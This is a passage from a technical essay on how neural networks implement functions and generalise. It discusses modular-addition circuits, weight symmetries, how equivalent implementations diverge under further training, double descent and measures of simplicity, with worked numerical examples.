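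Zhong and colleagues define the Pizza by the extra factor in its scores, not by the circuit that produces them. By this definition, a Clock and a Pizza compute different functions from inputs to scores. A full lookup table that copied Model A's scores would also have a distance irrelevance of 0.17. So the two models are not a counterexample to Kolchinsky's claim.

### One algorithm or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out one algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

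The exact Chinese remainder theorem lets one split a sum into smaller ones. To add 8 and 11 modulo 15, one can work modulo 3 and modulo 5 separately. The sum leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5, and the only number from 0 to 14 that fits both is 4. This method does not work for a prime modulus such as 59 or 113, because a prime cannot be split into smaller factors.

In McCracken and colleagues' version, each frequency narrows the answer to an approximate coset, their term for a group of numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle. Several frequencies together single out the right answer, as five did in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied.

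They also proved that a network needs few frequencies. Suppose it adds equally strong cosine scores for $m$ frequencies chosen at random, with modulus $n$. With a probability of at least $\rho$, the right answer leads every other by more than $\delta m$ if

$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

With $n=113$, $\rho=0.9$ and $\delta=0.1$, six frequencies are enough. With a modulus ten times as large, eight are enough.

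The theory was tested on transformers and on simpler networks with one to four hidden layers. In the first layer, most units responded to the sum of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$ with the same frequency. Replacing the units' responses with ideal waves usually left accuracy at 100 per cent, although later layers of the transformers also needed waves in $a+b$. With modulus 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to learn frequencies that gave exact cosets.

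McCracken and colleagues accept that the circuits can be very different. They compare them to implementations of a standard graph-search method, which can use different data structures and compile to different machine code. Their disagreement with Zhong and colleagues is therefore partly about how much detail an algorithm includes. The abstract description still rules out networks such as the full lookup table, because each of the table's units responds to one pair of numbers and has no frequency.

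A follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), makes the stronger claim that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". The researchers downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues, grouped the first-layer units by frequency, and looked at the signals that reached each group. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation, and the points formed a disc. Averaging two points on a circle produces such a disc, whereas adding their angles would produce a circle. A network with a different design, which receives the codes for the two numbers side by side, produced a doughnut shape in four dimensions, and its activity hardly depended on the difference between the numbers. The researchers regard the disc as a flattened doughnut, so they group all these networks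 together.

Their appendix is less clear-cut. The two kinds of transformer had very similar distributions of wave phases, but their average gradient symmetricity differed strongly. Some first-layer units in the networks with ordinary attention also responded partly to a wave in the sum, which is what the Clock computes. The theorem that excludes the Clock assumes that every first-layer unit responds to separate waves in $a$ and $b$, so it applies only as far as real units fit that description. The evidence suggests that networks with ordinary attention are much more like the Pizza than Zhong and colleagues thought, but it doesn't establish that the two kinds of network are the same inside.

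Papers from 2026 still use the older terms. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes the network that Nanda and colleagues studied as using the Clock. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which is about modular multiplication, cites the Clock and the Pizza as evidence that several algorithms exist for addition, and cites the work that unifies the two.

### Two readings of the same networks

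Researchers have similarly disagreed about networks that combine permutations, or rearrangements of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, and carrying out two in a row is equivalent to a single one of the 120. The network has to output that permutation.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) compared two earlier explanations of how a network combines two permutations. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues (2023) proposed that the network represents each permutation as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and gives the highest score to the permutation whose matrix matches the product. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Dashiell Stander and colleagues, 2023) proposed that units work with sets of related permutations, such as the 24 that move the first object to the third place. A unit has an activation near zero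 if the right answer belongs to its set, and otherwise raises the scores of the permutations outside the set.

Wu and colleagues found that both teams had described individual units correctly. In every network they examined, the weights of each unit came from the entries of one type of matrix and were roughly constant on sets of related permutations. But neither team had explained exactly how the units worked together. Wu and colleagues found that the matrices shuffle a small set of vectors, and that the network has a unit for each pair of vectors in the set. The simplest suitable set has five vectors, so the network needs 25 units.

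They then tested how much each explanation accounted for. They argued that really understanding a network should make it possible to guarantee its accuracy without trying every input. They wrote programs that used each explanation to try to guarantee accuracy this way, and ran them on 100 networks.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
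| Sets of related permutations | 0% | Not stated |
| Pairs of vectors | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix explanation either, because it did not specify how the ReLUs carry out the multiplication. With the vector explanation, they could guarantee at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks, but the guarantee was zero for about half. They could see that many of these networks did not fit the explanation. However, a guarantee of zero does not show that an explanation is false, since the program may have used needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

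What counts as "the algorithm" therefore depends on the level of description. The matrix and coset explanations are both true of single units, and the vector explanation adds how the units combine in about half the networks. McCracken and colleagues use a more abstract level and suggest that approximate cosets describe both these networks and networks that perform addition. Furman's "effective program" is ambiguous in the same way. Two networks may have the same effective program at one level and different ones at another, so a claim about it must specify the level to be precise.

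### Varying the inside while keeping the function

With trained networks, it is hard to separate a difference in implementation from a slight difference in function. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied a model in which this can be done exactly, a network with two layers of weights and no ReLUs:

$$\hat y=W_2W_1x$$

The output depends only on the product $W_2W_1$. The middle layer computes a list of values, $W_1x$, called the hidden representation. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ changes the hidden representation but leaves the function the same on every real input.

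Researchers often compare networks with each other, or with brains, by measuring which inputs have similar hidden representations. Braun and colleagues worked out when the training data determine these similarities. They divided the solutions with the lowest possible training error into four overlapping families.

| Family | What it minimises, besides training error | Do the data determine the similarities? |
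|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing else | No |
| Least-squares | Size of $W_2W_1$ | No |
| Minimum representation-norm | Size of the hidden representations plus size of $W_2$ | Yes |
| Minimum weight-norm | Size of $W_1$ plus size of $W_2$ | Yes |

The first two families leave enough freedom that Braun and colleagues could choose weights that arranged the hidden representations in the shape of an elephant while the network still performed its task. Conversely, changing only $W_2$ gives a different function with the same hidden representations. Similarity in either representations or function therefore doesn't prove similarity in the other.

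Braun and colleagues then asked whether some practical advantage might force a network to use representations that reflect its task. They considered low error on new data, robustness to noise in the inputs, and robustness to noise in the weights. Low error on new data does not force this, because it restricts only the product $W_2W_1$. Robustness to input noise doesn't either. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, it adds on average

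$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\|W_2W_1\|^2$$

to the loss, and this too depends only on the product. Noise in the weights is different. With suitable scaling, the loss it adds is proportional, apart from a constant, to

$$\|W_1X\|^2+\|W_2\|^2$$

where the columns of $X$ are the training inputs. Only the minimum representation-norm solutions minimise this, and for them the data determine the similarities.

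The toy network that computes $6x$ shows the same pattern. Suppose the only training example has $x=1$ and $y=6$, the loss is half the squared error, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Weights | Hidden value for $x=1$ | Loss without noise | Average loss with input noise | Average loss with weight noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 6) | 1 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.185 |
| (2, 3) | 2 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.065 |
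| (2.45, 2.45) | 2.45 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.060 |

All three settings compute the same function (up to rounding in the last one), so input noise affects them equally. Weight noise does nearly three times as much damage to (1, 6) as to (2, 3). The damage grows with $w_1^2+w_2^2$, which is also the quantity that weight decay penalises and, in this example, the trace of the Hessian. Robustness to weight noise is therefore closely related to flatness.

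Some of the solutions that Braun and colleagues compare agree only on the training inputs. If the training inputs never vary in some direction, the weights for that direction can take any value without affecting the training error, but they affect the output once noise moves an input in that direction. The general solutions differ in their robustness to input noise because they compute different functions on the noisy inputs.

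The results carried over to ReLU networks that classify handwritten digits. Braun and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 hidden units and changed them in ways that kept the function the same, at least on inputs like the training images. They rescaled units, duplicated them, or added units with outgoing weights of zero. Without noise, test error stayed the same. All three changes made the networks more sensitive to weight noise but not to input noise. Duplication did the least harm because the copies' errors partly averaged out. A fourth change, to weights for directions in which the training images never varied, made the networks sensitive to input noise but not to weight noise.

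### What equal functions must share

Which properties two finished networks must have in common depends on how closely their functions match.

| Property | Same answers on permitted inputs | Same scores on permitted inputs | Same scores on all real inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate on permitted inputs | Same | Same | Same |
| Loss and margins on permitted inputs | Can differ | Same | Same |
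| Effect of noise in the inputs | Can differ | Can differ | Same |
| Effect of noise in the weights | Can differ | Can differ | Can differ |
| Hidden representations and size of the weights | Can differ | Can differ | Can differ |

The Clock and the Pizza belong in the column for networks that give the same answers, which is why their margins can differ. Networks A and B for addition modulo 2 had the same scores on all four permitted pairs but different scores halfway between them, so noise in the inputs can affect them differently. Braun and colleagues' linear networks that differ only by a matrix $Q$ give the same outputs for all real inputs. Noise in the weights can still affect them differently, but they may then no longer compute the same function.

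## Further training from two implementations of one function

Unlike noise, training changes a network's weights in a direction that depends on the data. Furman's strongest claim in the comments under *Deep learning as program synthesis* is that training can make two implementations of one function diverge, because their gradients can differ. Researchers can test this claim without first agreeing on what an effective program is.

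### What the gradient depends on

Because the weights affect the loss only through the network's outputs, the chain rule of calculus splits the gradient for each training example into two factors:

$$\nabla_\theta L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell'\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_i)$$

Here $\ell'$ is the rate at which the loss on an example changes with the output. It depends only on the output and the right answer, so it is the same for two implementations of one function. The other factor, $\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_i)$, is the rate at which the output changes with each weight. It depends on the weights, so it can differ between the two implementations.

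One small training step then changes the output on any input $x$, whether or not $x$ was in the training set, by about

$$-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n K_\theta(x,x_i)\,\ell'\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big),\qquad K_\theta(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x')$$

$K_\theta$ is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly training on $x'$ changes the output on $x$. Two networks that compute the same function but have different kernels can therefore give different outputs after a single training step.

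Kolchinsky's example shows how large the difference can be. In the full lookup table for addition modulo 113, every pair of numbers has its own hidden unit. If training changes only the table's outgoing weights, the kernel is zero for any two different pairs, so training on one pair doesn't affect the network's answer for another. A network trained this way on 30 per cent of the subtraction table will learn those pairs and go on adding the rest. Its answers on the held-out pairs will be right only when the second number is 0, which is true of one pair in 113. A Fourier network uses the same weights for many pairs, so training on some pairs also changes its scores on others. It can therefore learn to subtract the held-out pairs too, although this isn't guaranteed.

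### Two features and one new example

A network with four weights is small enough to follow all the way through training. It computes

$$f(x_1,x_2)=u_1v_1x_1+u_2v_2x_2$$

In network A, all four weights are 1. Network B is the same except that $u_1=10$ and $v_1=0.1$. The products $u_1v_1$ and $u_2v_2$ equal 1 in both networks, so both compute $x_1+x_2$ on every real input.

Suppose we train each network on one new example, $x=(1,1)$ with $y=3$, using half the squared error as the loss. Both networks output 2, so $\ell'=2-3=-1$ for both. The gradient is $\ell' v_1=-v_1$ for $u_1$ and $\ell' u_1=-u_1$ for $v_1$.

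| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for $(u_1,v_1,u_2,v_2)$ | (−1, −1, −1, −1) | (−0.1, −10, −1, −1) |
| Products after one step with $\eta=0.001$ | 1.002 and 1.002 | 1.100 and 1.002 |
| Products at the end of training | 1.50 and 1.50 | 1.98 and 1.02 |
| Final output on (1, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| Final output on (1, 0) | 1.50 | 1.98 |
| Final output on (0, 1) | 1.50 | 1.02 |

The large weight $u_1$ in network B makes the output very sensitive to $v_1$. Gradient descent therefore raises $v_1$ from 0.1 to about 0.198, which almost closes the gap by itself, and the other weights hardly move. In network A the two features have the same weights, so each supplies half of the increase.

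The final values follow from a short calculation. When the steps are very small, training multiplies $u_1+v_1$ and $u_2+v_2$ by the same growing factor $g$, and divides $u_1-v_1$ and $u_2-v_2$ by it. In network B, $u_1+v_1$ starts at 10.1 and $u_1-v_1$ at 9.9. Since a product $uv$ equals a quarter of $(u+v)^2-(u-v)^2$, the two products are

$$u_1v_1=\frac{10.1^2g^2-9.9^2/g^2}{4},\qquad u_2v_2=g^2$$

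Training stops when they add up to 3, which happens at $g^2\approx1.02$. In network A both products equal $g^2$, so both end at 1.5.

The two networks began with the same function and were trained on the same example with the same method. Their outputs at (1, 0) now differ by almost half a unit. Furman's claim is therefore true, at least of this network.

### When equal functions stay equal

Some pairs of implementations keep computing the same function under further training. For example, a third version of the network, with $u_1=0.1$ and $v_1=10$, has the same kernel as B, and the two compute the same function throughout gradient descent. The same holds for any two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units.

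Two networks that compute the same function also continue to do so if they fit every training example exactly and the loss is the squared error. In that case $\ell'$ is zero on every example, so training changes neither network's weights. Their functions can diverge only if training adds new data or a penalty such as weight decay.

A large change to the weights can make no difference to further training. The shift Opazo used to inflate the flatness bound leaves the gradient of the usual loss unchanged, because the contributions from the different answers cancel. This fits his finding that the paired networks grokked at the same step.

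At the other extreme, one implementation can learn something that another cannot learn at all. Suppose that $u_2=v_2=1$ and that the network ignores $x_1$ and computes $x_2$, which it can do with $(u_1,v_1)=(0,0)$ or $(1,0)$. Suppose both versions are then trained on $x=(1,0)$ with $y=1$. If $(u_1,v_1)$ starts at $(1,0)$, the gradient raises $v_1$ and the network soon fits the example. If it starts at $(0,0)$, neither weight ever changes, because each one's gradient is multiplied by the other weight, which is zero. Furman told another commenter that, in general, the gradient is zero in any direction of weight space in which the function does not change, so gradient descent has difficulty leaving places with many such directions.

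### From addition to subtraction

On modular arithmetic, the closest experiment to this test is in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026). They trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 ReLUs on 60 per cent of the sums modulo 31. Their ordinary method was Adam with weight decay. Adam is a common variant of gradient descent that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. In units that receive small gradients, the decay outweighs the gradient updates and shrinks the outgoing weights almost to zero.

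In the modified method, the researchers rescaled the gradients before each step so that every unit in the first hidden layer received one of the same length. They left the directions alone. To count the units that a network was really using, they took the length $a_j$ of each unit's outgoing weights and computed

$$\frac{\big(\sum_j a_j\big)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

The effective count is 4 for four units of equal length and 1.6 for units of lengths 3, 1, 0 and 0. Ordinary training produced concentrated circuits with an effective count of about 154 units, while the modified method spread the computation over about 254. Tests of the frequencies and scores indicated that both kinds of network used the Fourier algorithm.

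The functions were close but not equal. Averaged over ten seeds, the concentrated networks answered 99.5 per cent of held-out sums correctly and the distributed ones 97.2 per cent. Since both fitted their training pairs, their answers must have agreed on average on at least 98.7 per cent of the whole table, though their scores may have differed more.

Sager and colleagues then continued training both kinds of network, now on subtraction, by the ordinary method, and counted the epochs (passes through the training set) until held-out accuracy reached 90 per cent. The concentrated networks took 640 epochs and the distributed ones 1,540. New networks with random starting weights took 1,410, so having learned addition more than halved the number of epochs for the concentrated networks but did not reduce it for the distributed ones.

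The 2.3-point gap in addition accuracy leaves some doubt about the cause, but two follow-up experiments narrow the gap. In one, the researchers made two copies of each of five trained networks and continued training them on addition, one copy by each method. The copies ended at 99.6 and 98.7 per cent on addition. On subtraction, the distributed copies took 1,052 epochs on average, compared with 608 for the concentrated copies, and the distributed copy was slower in all five pairs.

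The other experiment compares networks whose functions are even closer to equal. A concentrated network contains 75 to 96 units whose outgoing weights are less than a tenth of the average length. The researchers set all the weights of these units to zero, which left held-out accuracy on addition unchanged at 99.6 per cent. Like the pair (0, 0) above, such units receive no gradient, so they stayed at zero during further training. The table gives the average number of epochs needed to reach 90 per cent accuracy on five new tasks.

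| New task (modulo 31) | Concentrated | Concentrated, nearly unused units removed | Distributed | Random starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a-b$ | 652 | 1,204 | 1,480 | 1,300 |
| $b-a$ | 528 | 1,020 | 1,440 | 1,304 |
| $a+b+7$ | 204 | 204 | 224 | 1,356 |
| $a+b$ with the answers relabelled at random | 560 | 452 | 464 | 1,308 |
| $a\times b$ | 1,940 | 2,324 | 1,988 | 1,148 |

Removing units that did almost nothing for addition nearly doubled the time needed to learn subtraction. The researchers estimate that these units account for about two thirds of the concentrated networks' advantage on $a-b$ and about half on $b-a$. They were spare capacity that training on the new task could use. Another control supports this explanation. Networks that the researchers forced to have the same effective count as the concentrated ones, but no nearly unused units, took 740 epochs to learn subtraction,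 compared with 464 for ordinary networks in the same experiment.

The concentrated networks' advantage depends on the task. They had no consistent advantage at adding 7 or relabelling the answers, which require only a new way of reading the sum. For multiplication, which needs a different representation of the numbers, every kind of network did worse than one that started from scratch. The distributed networks withstood more deletions. When the researchers deleted units one at a time, always choosing the most damaging one, the distributed networks' accuracy on addition fell below 50 per cent after about 61 deletions, compared with 23 for the concentrated networks.

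Sager and colleagues measured how fast the networks learned subtraction. They did not show that the distributed networks end up worse at it if training continues for long enough. But if the length of training is fixed, the difference in speed becomes a difference in risk. In the main comparison, every concentrated network reached 90 per cent on subtraction within 800 epochs, and no distributed network did so before 1,200. Stopping at 1,000 epochs would have produced quite different functions in the two groups.

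### Moving the weights before training resumes

*Symmetry Teleportation for Accelerated Optimization* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2022) describes a method, called teleportation, that changes the implementation during training. At chosen moments, the method searches for a change to the weights that leaves the loss the same and makes the gradient as large as possible. It applies this change, then continues with ordinary gradient descent.

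The four-weight network shows why this can help. When steps are very small, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient. This is 4 for network A and 102.01 for network B, so B's loss falls about 25 times as fast at first. B also ends at a different function, so in this example a change made for speed affects generalisation too.

Zhao and colleagues prove that a move brings no benefit if it only rotates or reflects the list of weights and all weights have the same step size, because the gradient keeps its length and the loss falls at the same rate. They also give a condition under which a longer gradient stays longer for a given number of steps. The condition depends on the step size times a constant $L$ that limits how quickly the gradient's length can change as the weights change. If that product is 0.01, the new gradient must start about 7.4 times as long as the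 old one to guarantee that it is still at least as long after 100 steps.

How closely teleportation preserves the function depends on the network. In linear networks, it can use the same invertible matrices as Braun and colleagues did, which leave the function unchanged on every input. For nonlinear networks, Zhao and colleagues derive a change that depends on the data. It preserves the outputs on the examples used to calculate it, but outputs on other inputs may differ. In their experiments, which included classifying handwritten digits, teleportation made the training loss fall faster, as intended, but this provides little evidence about later generalisation.

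In a follow-up, *Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries* (2023), Zhao, Walters and colleagues did measure generalisation. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and teleported them once, at epoch 20, towards weights with a chosen property. They then resumed training and recorded the loss on test images, averaged over five runs.

Two of the properties were sharpness and the curvature of the minimum, which measures how tightly the set of equally good weights bends. In the earlier two-weight example, the curvature of the line $w_1w_2=1$ is 0.71 at (1, 1) and 0.002 at (10, 0.1), where the line is almost straight.

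| | Correlation with validation loss across 100 CIFAR-10 networks | Effect of one teleportation on later loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | 0.899 | Slightly lower after a move to flatter weights; no effect after a move to sharper ones |
| Curvature of the minimum | −0.167 | Lower after a move to higher curvature; higher after a move to lower curvature |

Sharpness predicted very well which finished networks had a high loss, but deliberately changing it had very little effect. Changing curvature had a larger effect, even though curvature was a poor predictor of loss. A property of the weights can therefore be good evidence about generalisation without being useful to change, and vice versa.

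These results do not strongly support Furman, because the functions were not equal at the moment of the move. Zhao and colleagues' formula requires a matrix to be invertible, which it usually is not, so they used an approximation. They report only that the loss on the batch of examples used for the move often changed little. They also liken the resulting errors to a warm restart, a temporary increase in the learning rate that can itself affect the outcome. Some of the later difference may therefore come from a difference in function that already existed when training resumed. Zhao and colleagues have no settled explanation for the effect of curvature, which in their simple geometric examples depends on the shape of the curve.

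### One picture from two kinds of network

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks whose functions match much more closely. Each network draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's position and distance from the centre as inputs and outputs the pixel's colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every permitted input.

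Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Visitors chose one or more parents from 15 images at a time, and the software produced mutated offspring. Over many generations, people found thousands of images, including a skull. The researchers rewrote the network that produces the skull in a regular layered form without altering its computation. They then trained a second network of the same form, starting from random weights, to reproduce the picture by gradient descent. The two skulls look effectively identical.

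The networks have little in common internally. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. The trained network shows no symmetry until its final output, and its hidden units form a patchwork of unrelated patterns. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network handles one regularity with several disconnected mechanisms, and "entangled" means that mechanisms for unrelated things interfere with one another. They suspect that ordinary training tends to produce such representations, including in large models, and that these representations harm generalisation, creativity and continued learning.

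A function of one variable shows how the harm could come about. Suppose one network computes $w|x|$, with a single weight for both sides of zero, and another has a separate weight for each side:

$$f(x)=a\,[x]_+ + b\,[-x]_+$$

With $w=a=b=1$, both networks compute $|x|$. Training on the example $x=1$, $y=2$ raises the first network's shared weight $w$ to 2, so it also gives 2 at $x=-1$. In the second network, which has separate weights, $a$ rises to 2 while $b$ stays at 1, so it still gives 1 at $x=-1$. If the new data are symmetric, only the network with the shared weight generalises. The separate weights do better if only the right-hand side has changed.

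The experiments on the skull did not include this kind of training. The researchers varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing some weights opened the mouth or made one eye wink, and the picture generally remained a skull. In the trained network, every weight they varied produced meaningless distortions. They tried to choose examples that showed each network at its best, and they published the full set. To test whether the disorder came from looking at individual weights, they also moved along random directions in weight space, and found the same contrast.

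This is good evidence that two networks that produce the same picture can have very different neighbourhoods in weight space, as Furman's argument requires. But like the weight noise that Braun and colleagues used, it does not show where further training would lead. Gradient descent changes many weights together in a direction that the new data determine, and it might find a coherent path even if the effects of changing single weights look chaotic. Testing this would require training both networks on part of an altered skull and comparing them on the rest. The claim that fracture harms later generalisation is still a hypothesis, as the researchers call it.

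Their evidence from language models concerns a different question. In three trials of each sum, GPT-3, an early large language model, always added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers correctly, but always gave 10 as the total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-3 may well have separate mechanisms for counting different things, but because the second answer is wrong, the example does not involve two implementations of one function.

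### The reply from the function's side

Kolchinsky can accept all of this. After training on the new example, networks A and B compute different functions, and each network's risk depends only on the function it now computes.

Nor does the example make one implementation better than the other. Many rules give 3 on (1, 1), and which network does better depends on which of them is true. Here are the average squared errors on (1, 0) and (0, 1):

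| True rule | Network A after training | Network B after training |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5x_1+1.5x_2$ | 0 | 0.23 |
| $2x_1+x_2$ | 0.25 | 0.0004 |
| $x_1+2x_2$ | 0.25 | 0.96 |

Starting from A's weights gives training an inductive bias towards treating both features as having changed equally, while starting from B's gives it a bias towards treating nearly all the change as being in the first. A learner includes its starting weights, so training from A and training from B are different learners, even though A and B compute the same function.

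Let $T(\theta,S)$ be the weights that training reaches from $\theta$ on the training set $S$. The risk now and the risk later are

$$R(f_\theta)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R\big(f_{T(\theta,S)}\big)$$

The function $f_\theta$ determines how well a trained model performs on new inputs, but how well it performs after further training also depends on $\theta$ and the training method. People often mean performance after further training when they say that a trained model generalises well to new tasks. In ungrokking, a network that generalises well stops doing so when it is trained further.

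The weights alone do not determine the later risk either. Sager and colleagues prove this for a simple linear model much like the four-weight network. Suppose $u_1=v_1=0.1$ and $u_2=v_2=0.2$, so the products are 0.01 and 0.04, and training must make them add up to 1. Ordinary gradient descent with very small steps preserves the ratio between the products and ends at 0.20 and 0.80. If each feature instead receives a gradient of the same length, training adds the same amount to every weight, and the products end at about 0.43 and 0.57. The two cases differ only in the update rule.

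## Measuring simplicity by parameter count or by function

Explaining generalisation by a preference for simplicity requires a way to measure simplicity, and the easiest is to count parameters. Enrico Fermi attributed to John von Neumann the joke that four parameters are enough to fit an elephant and a fifth will make it wiggle its trunk.

The full lookup table for addition modulo 113 shows why Kolchinsky thought the parameter count uninformative. Each of its 12,769 hidden units has 226 incoming weights, a bias and 113 outgoing weights, which makes 4,341,460 parameters in total, or about 139 million bits at 32 bits each. The same architecture can hold an adder like the 256-unit one that Swaroop built from perfect waves, with the weights in all the other units set to zero, or a network that has memorised random answers. All three networks have the same number of parameters, so their raw descriptions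 have the same length.

Adding an idle unit to any of these networks adds 340 parameters and leaves the network's function unchanged. Parameter count is therefore a property of the architecture, and it can differ between two networks that compute the same function by the same algorithm.

### Large networks that generalise well

According to classical learning theory, a model with more parameters can usually fit more functions, so a good fit to the training data is weaker evidence that it has found the right one. But in the random-label experiment on CIFAR10, which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues published in 2017, two networks had the same number of parameters and only the one trained on correct labels generalised. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) quotes a test that Zhang and colleagues later proposed, which parameter count fails, that a measure cannot explain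 generalisation if it is the same for real and random labels.

The smallest networks that fit the data do not generalise best either. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), the network that generalised best had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the training set.

In a pattern called double descent, a model's error on new data first falls as the model gains parameters, then rises to a peak near the point where it can just fit every training example, and then falls again. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues made the pattern famous in 2019 and found it in decision trees and linear regression as well as neural networks. Wilson traces it back at least to work by Manfred Opper and colleagues in 1989.

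Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, repeated Belkin and colleagues' experiments without neural networks and found that the parameter count had hidden a change of model. A decision tree sorts inputs into groups, called leaves, and predicts the average training answer in each leaf. Belkin and colleagues had added leaves to a single tree until it could not grow, and had then added more trees and averaged their predictions. The total number of leaves rose throughout, but the error peaked exactly where they switched from adding leaves to adding trees. Adding leaves with the number of trees fixed gave an ordinary U-shaped or falling error curve, and adding trees of a fixed size only reduced the error. Curth and colleagues could move the peak, or remove it, by switching earlier.

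Linear regression is similar. When parameters outnumber examples, infinitely many solutions fit the data exactly, and the usual method is to take the one with the smallest weights. Curth and colleagues prove that with $n$ examples this is equivalent to fitting only $n$ parameters, to features computed from the inputs alone. Adding more parameters improves those features, but the number being fitted stays at $n$.

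### Effective numbers of parameters

Curth and colleagues replace the raw count with an effective number of parameters. It applies to any method whose prediction for a new input $x$ is a weighted sum of the training answers, $\hat f(x)=\sum_i s_i(x)\,y_i$. For a single input, the effective number is

$$p(x)=n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i(x)^2$$

and for a set of inputs it is the average of these values. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and each tree has a separate leaf for every one of them. A single tree then predicts by copying one training answer, so one $s_i$ is 1, the rest are 0, and the effective number is 1,000. If ten trees copy ten different answers and we average them, ten of the $s_i$ are 0.1 and the effective number falls to 100, although the number of leaves has risen from 1,000 to 10,000. On a training input every tree copies that input's own answer, so the effective number there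 is still 1,000. Curth and colleagues therefore measure it on new inputs. When they plotted error against this quantity, the double-descent curves for trees, linear regression and boosting (another method that combines trees) folded back into the traditional U shape. They did not test deep networks.

The effective number of parameters is a property of the learner, not of the function it returns. If all 1,000 training answers are 7, one tree and ten trees return the same constant function, but their effective numbers are still 1,000 and 100.

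Wilson relies on a different quantity, the effective dimensionality of the Hessian. If $\lambda_i$ are the Hessian's eigenvalues (its curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions) and $\alpha$ is a positive constant, it is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\alpha}$$

A direction in which the loss curves steeply adds almost 1 to the sum and a flat direction adds almost nothing, so the effective dimensionality $N_{\text{eff}}$ roughly counts the parameters that the data determine. In Wilson's account, larger networks have more flat solutions, training finds them more easily, and the effective dimensionality falls during the second descent. He shows this pattern for an image classifier on CIFAR-100 and for a linear model.

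$N_{\text{eff}}$, like other measures based on the Hessian, can differ between implementations of the same function. For the two-weight network $w_2[w_1x]_+$ with $\alpha=1$, it is 0.67 at (1, 1) and 0.99 at (10, 0.1). Wilson accepts that such measures depend on how the weights represent the function. Curth and colleagues object that a closely related measure cannot explain double descent in linear regression, because it does not fall once parameters outnumber examples. The algebra supports them, since adding a feature to a linear model never lowers the Hessian's non-zero eigenvalues. $N_{\text{eff}}$ can therefore fall only if something else also changes, such as the scale of the features or the value of $\alpha$.

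The raw parameter count still matters because it determines how much memory a network needs and limits how much the network can store. For example, 3,831 random answers between 0 and 112 contain about 26,000 bits, so no network with fewer than 817 weights of 32 bits can memorise every such list. In ordinary linear regression with fewer parameters than examples, Curth and colleagues' effective number of parameters equals the raw count when measured on the training inputs, so the old intuition was sound for the models it came from.

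### Kolmogorov complexity

Kolchinsky suggested measuring the simplicity of the function itself by its Kolmogorov complexity. *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) gives the standard definition. The complexity $K_U(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal machine $U$ print $x$. For a function with finitely many inputs, $x$ is the list of its outputs, with the inputs taken in a fixed order.

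For modulus 113, the list has 12,769 answers. Each takes $\log_2 113\approx6.82$ bits, so the full table takes about 87,000 bits. But this line of Python prints it too:

`print([(a+b)%113 for a in range(113) for b in range(113)])`

It has 58 characters, or 464 bits at eight bits each. Hardly any other table has a description this short. There are fewer than $2^m$ programs shorter than $m$ bits, so fewer than one table in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits.

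The lookup network and the Fourier network have the same table of answers, so their functions have the same Kolmogorov complexity if "function" means the mapping from inputs to answers. If it means the mapping from inputs to scores, the complexity may be much greater. A network's 1,442,897 scores take up 46 million bits at 32 bits each, and any noise in them may have no short description even when the answers follow a simple rule.

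*Deep learning as program synthesis* describes the trigonometric algorithm as simpler "in a sense" than the memorised solution that comes before it. Kolmogorov complexity gives one such sense, though the difference is smaller than it may seem. Any trained network's function can be described by giving the program that trained it, the random seed and the data. Suppose the training program takes 2,000 characters, or 16,000 bits. Specifying which 3,831 of the 12,769 pairs were in the training set takes about 11,000 more, and the rule for addition supplies their answers. The memorised function therefore has a complexity of at most about 27,000 bits. This description is far shorter than a random table would need, but still far longer than the program for addition.

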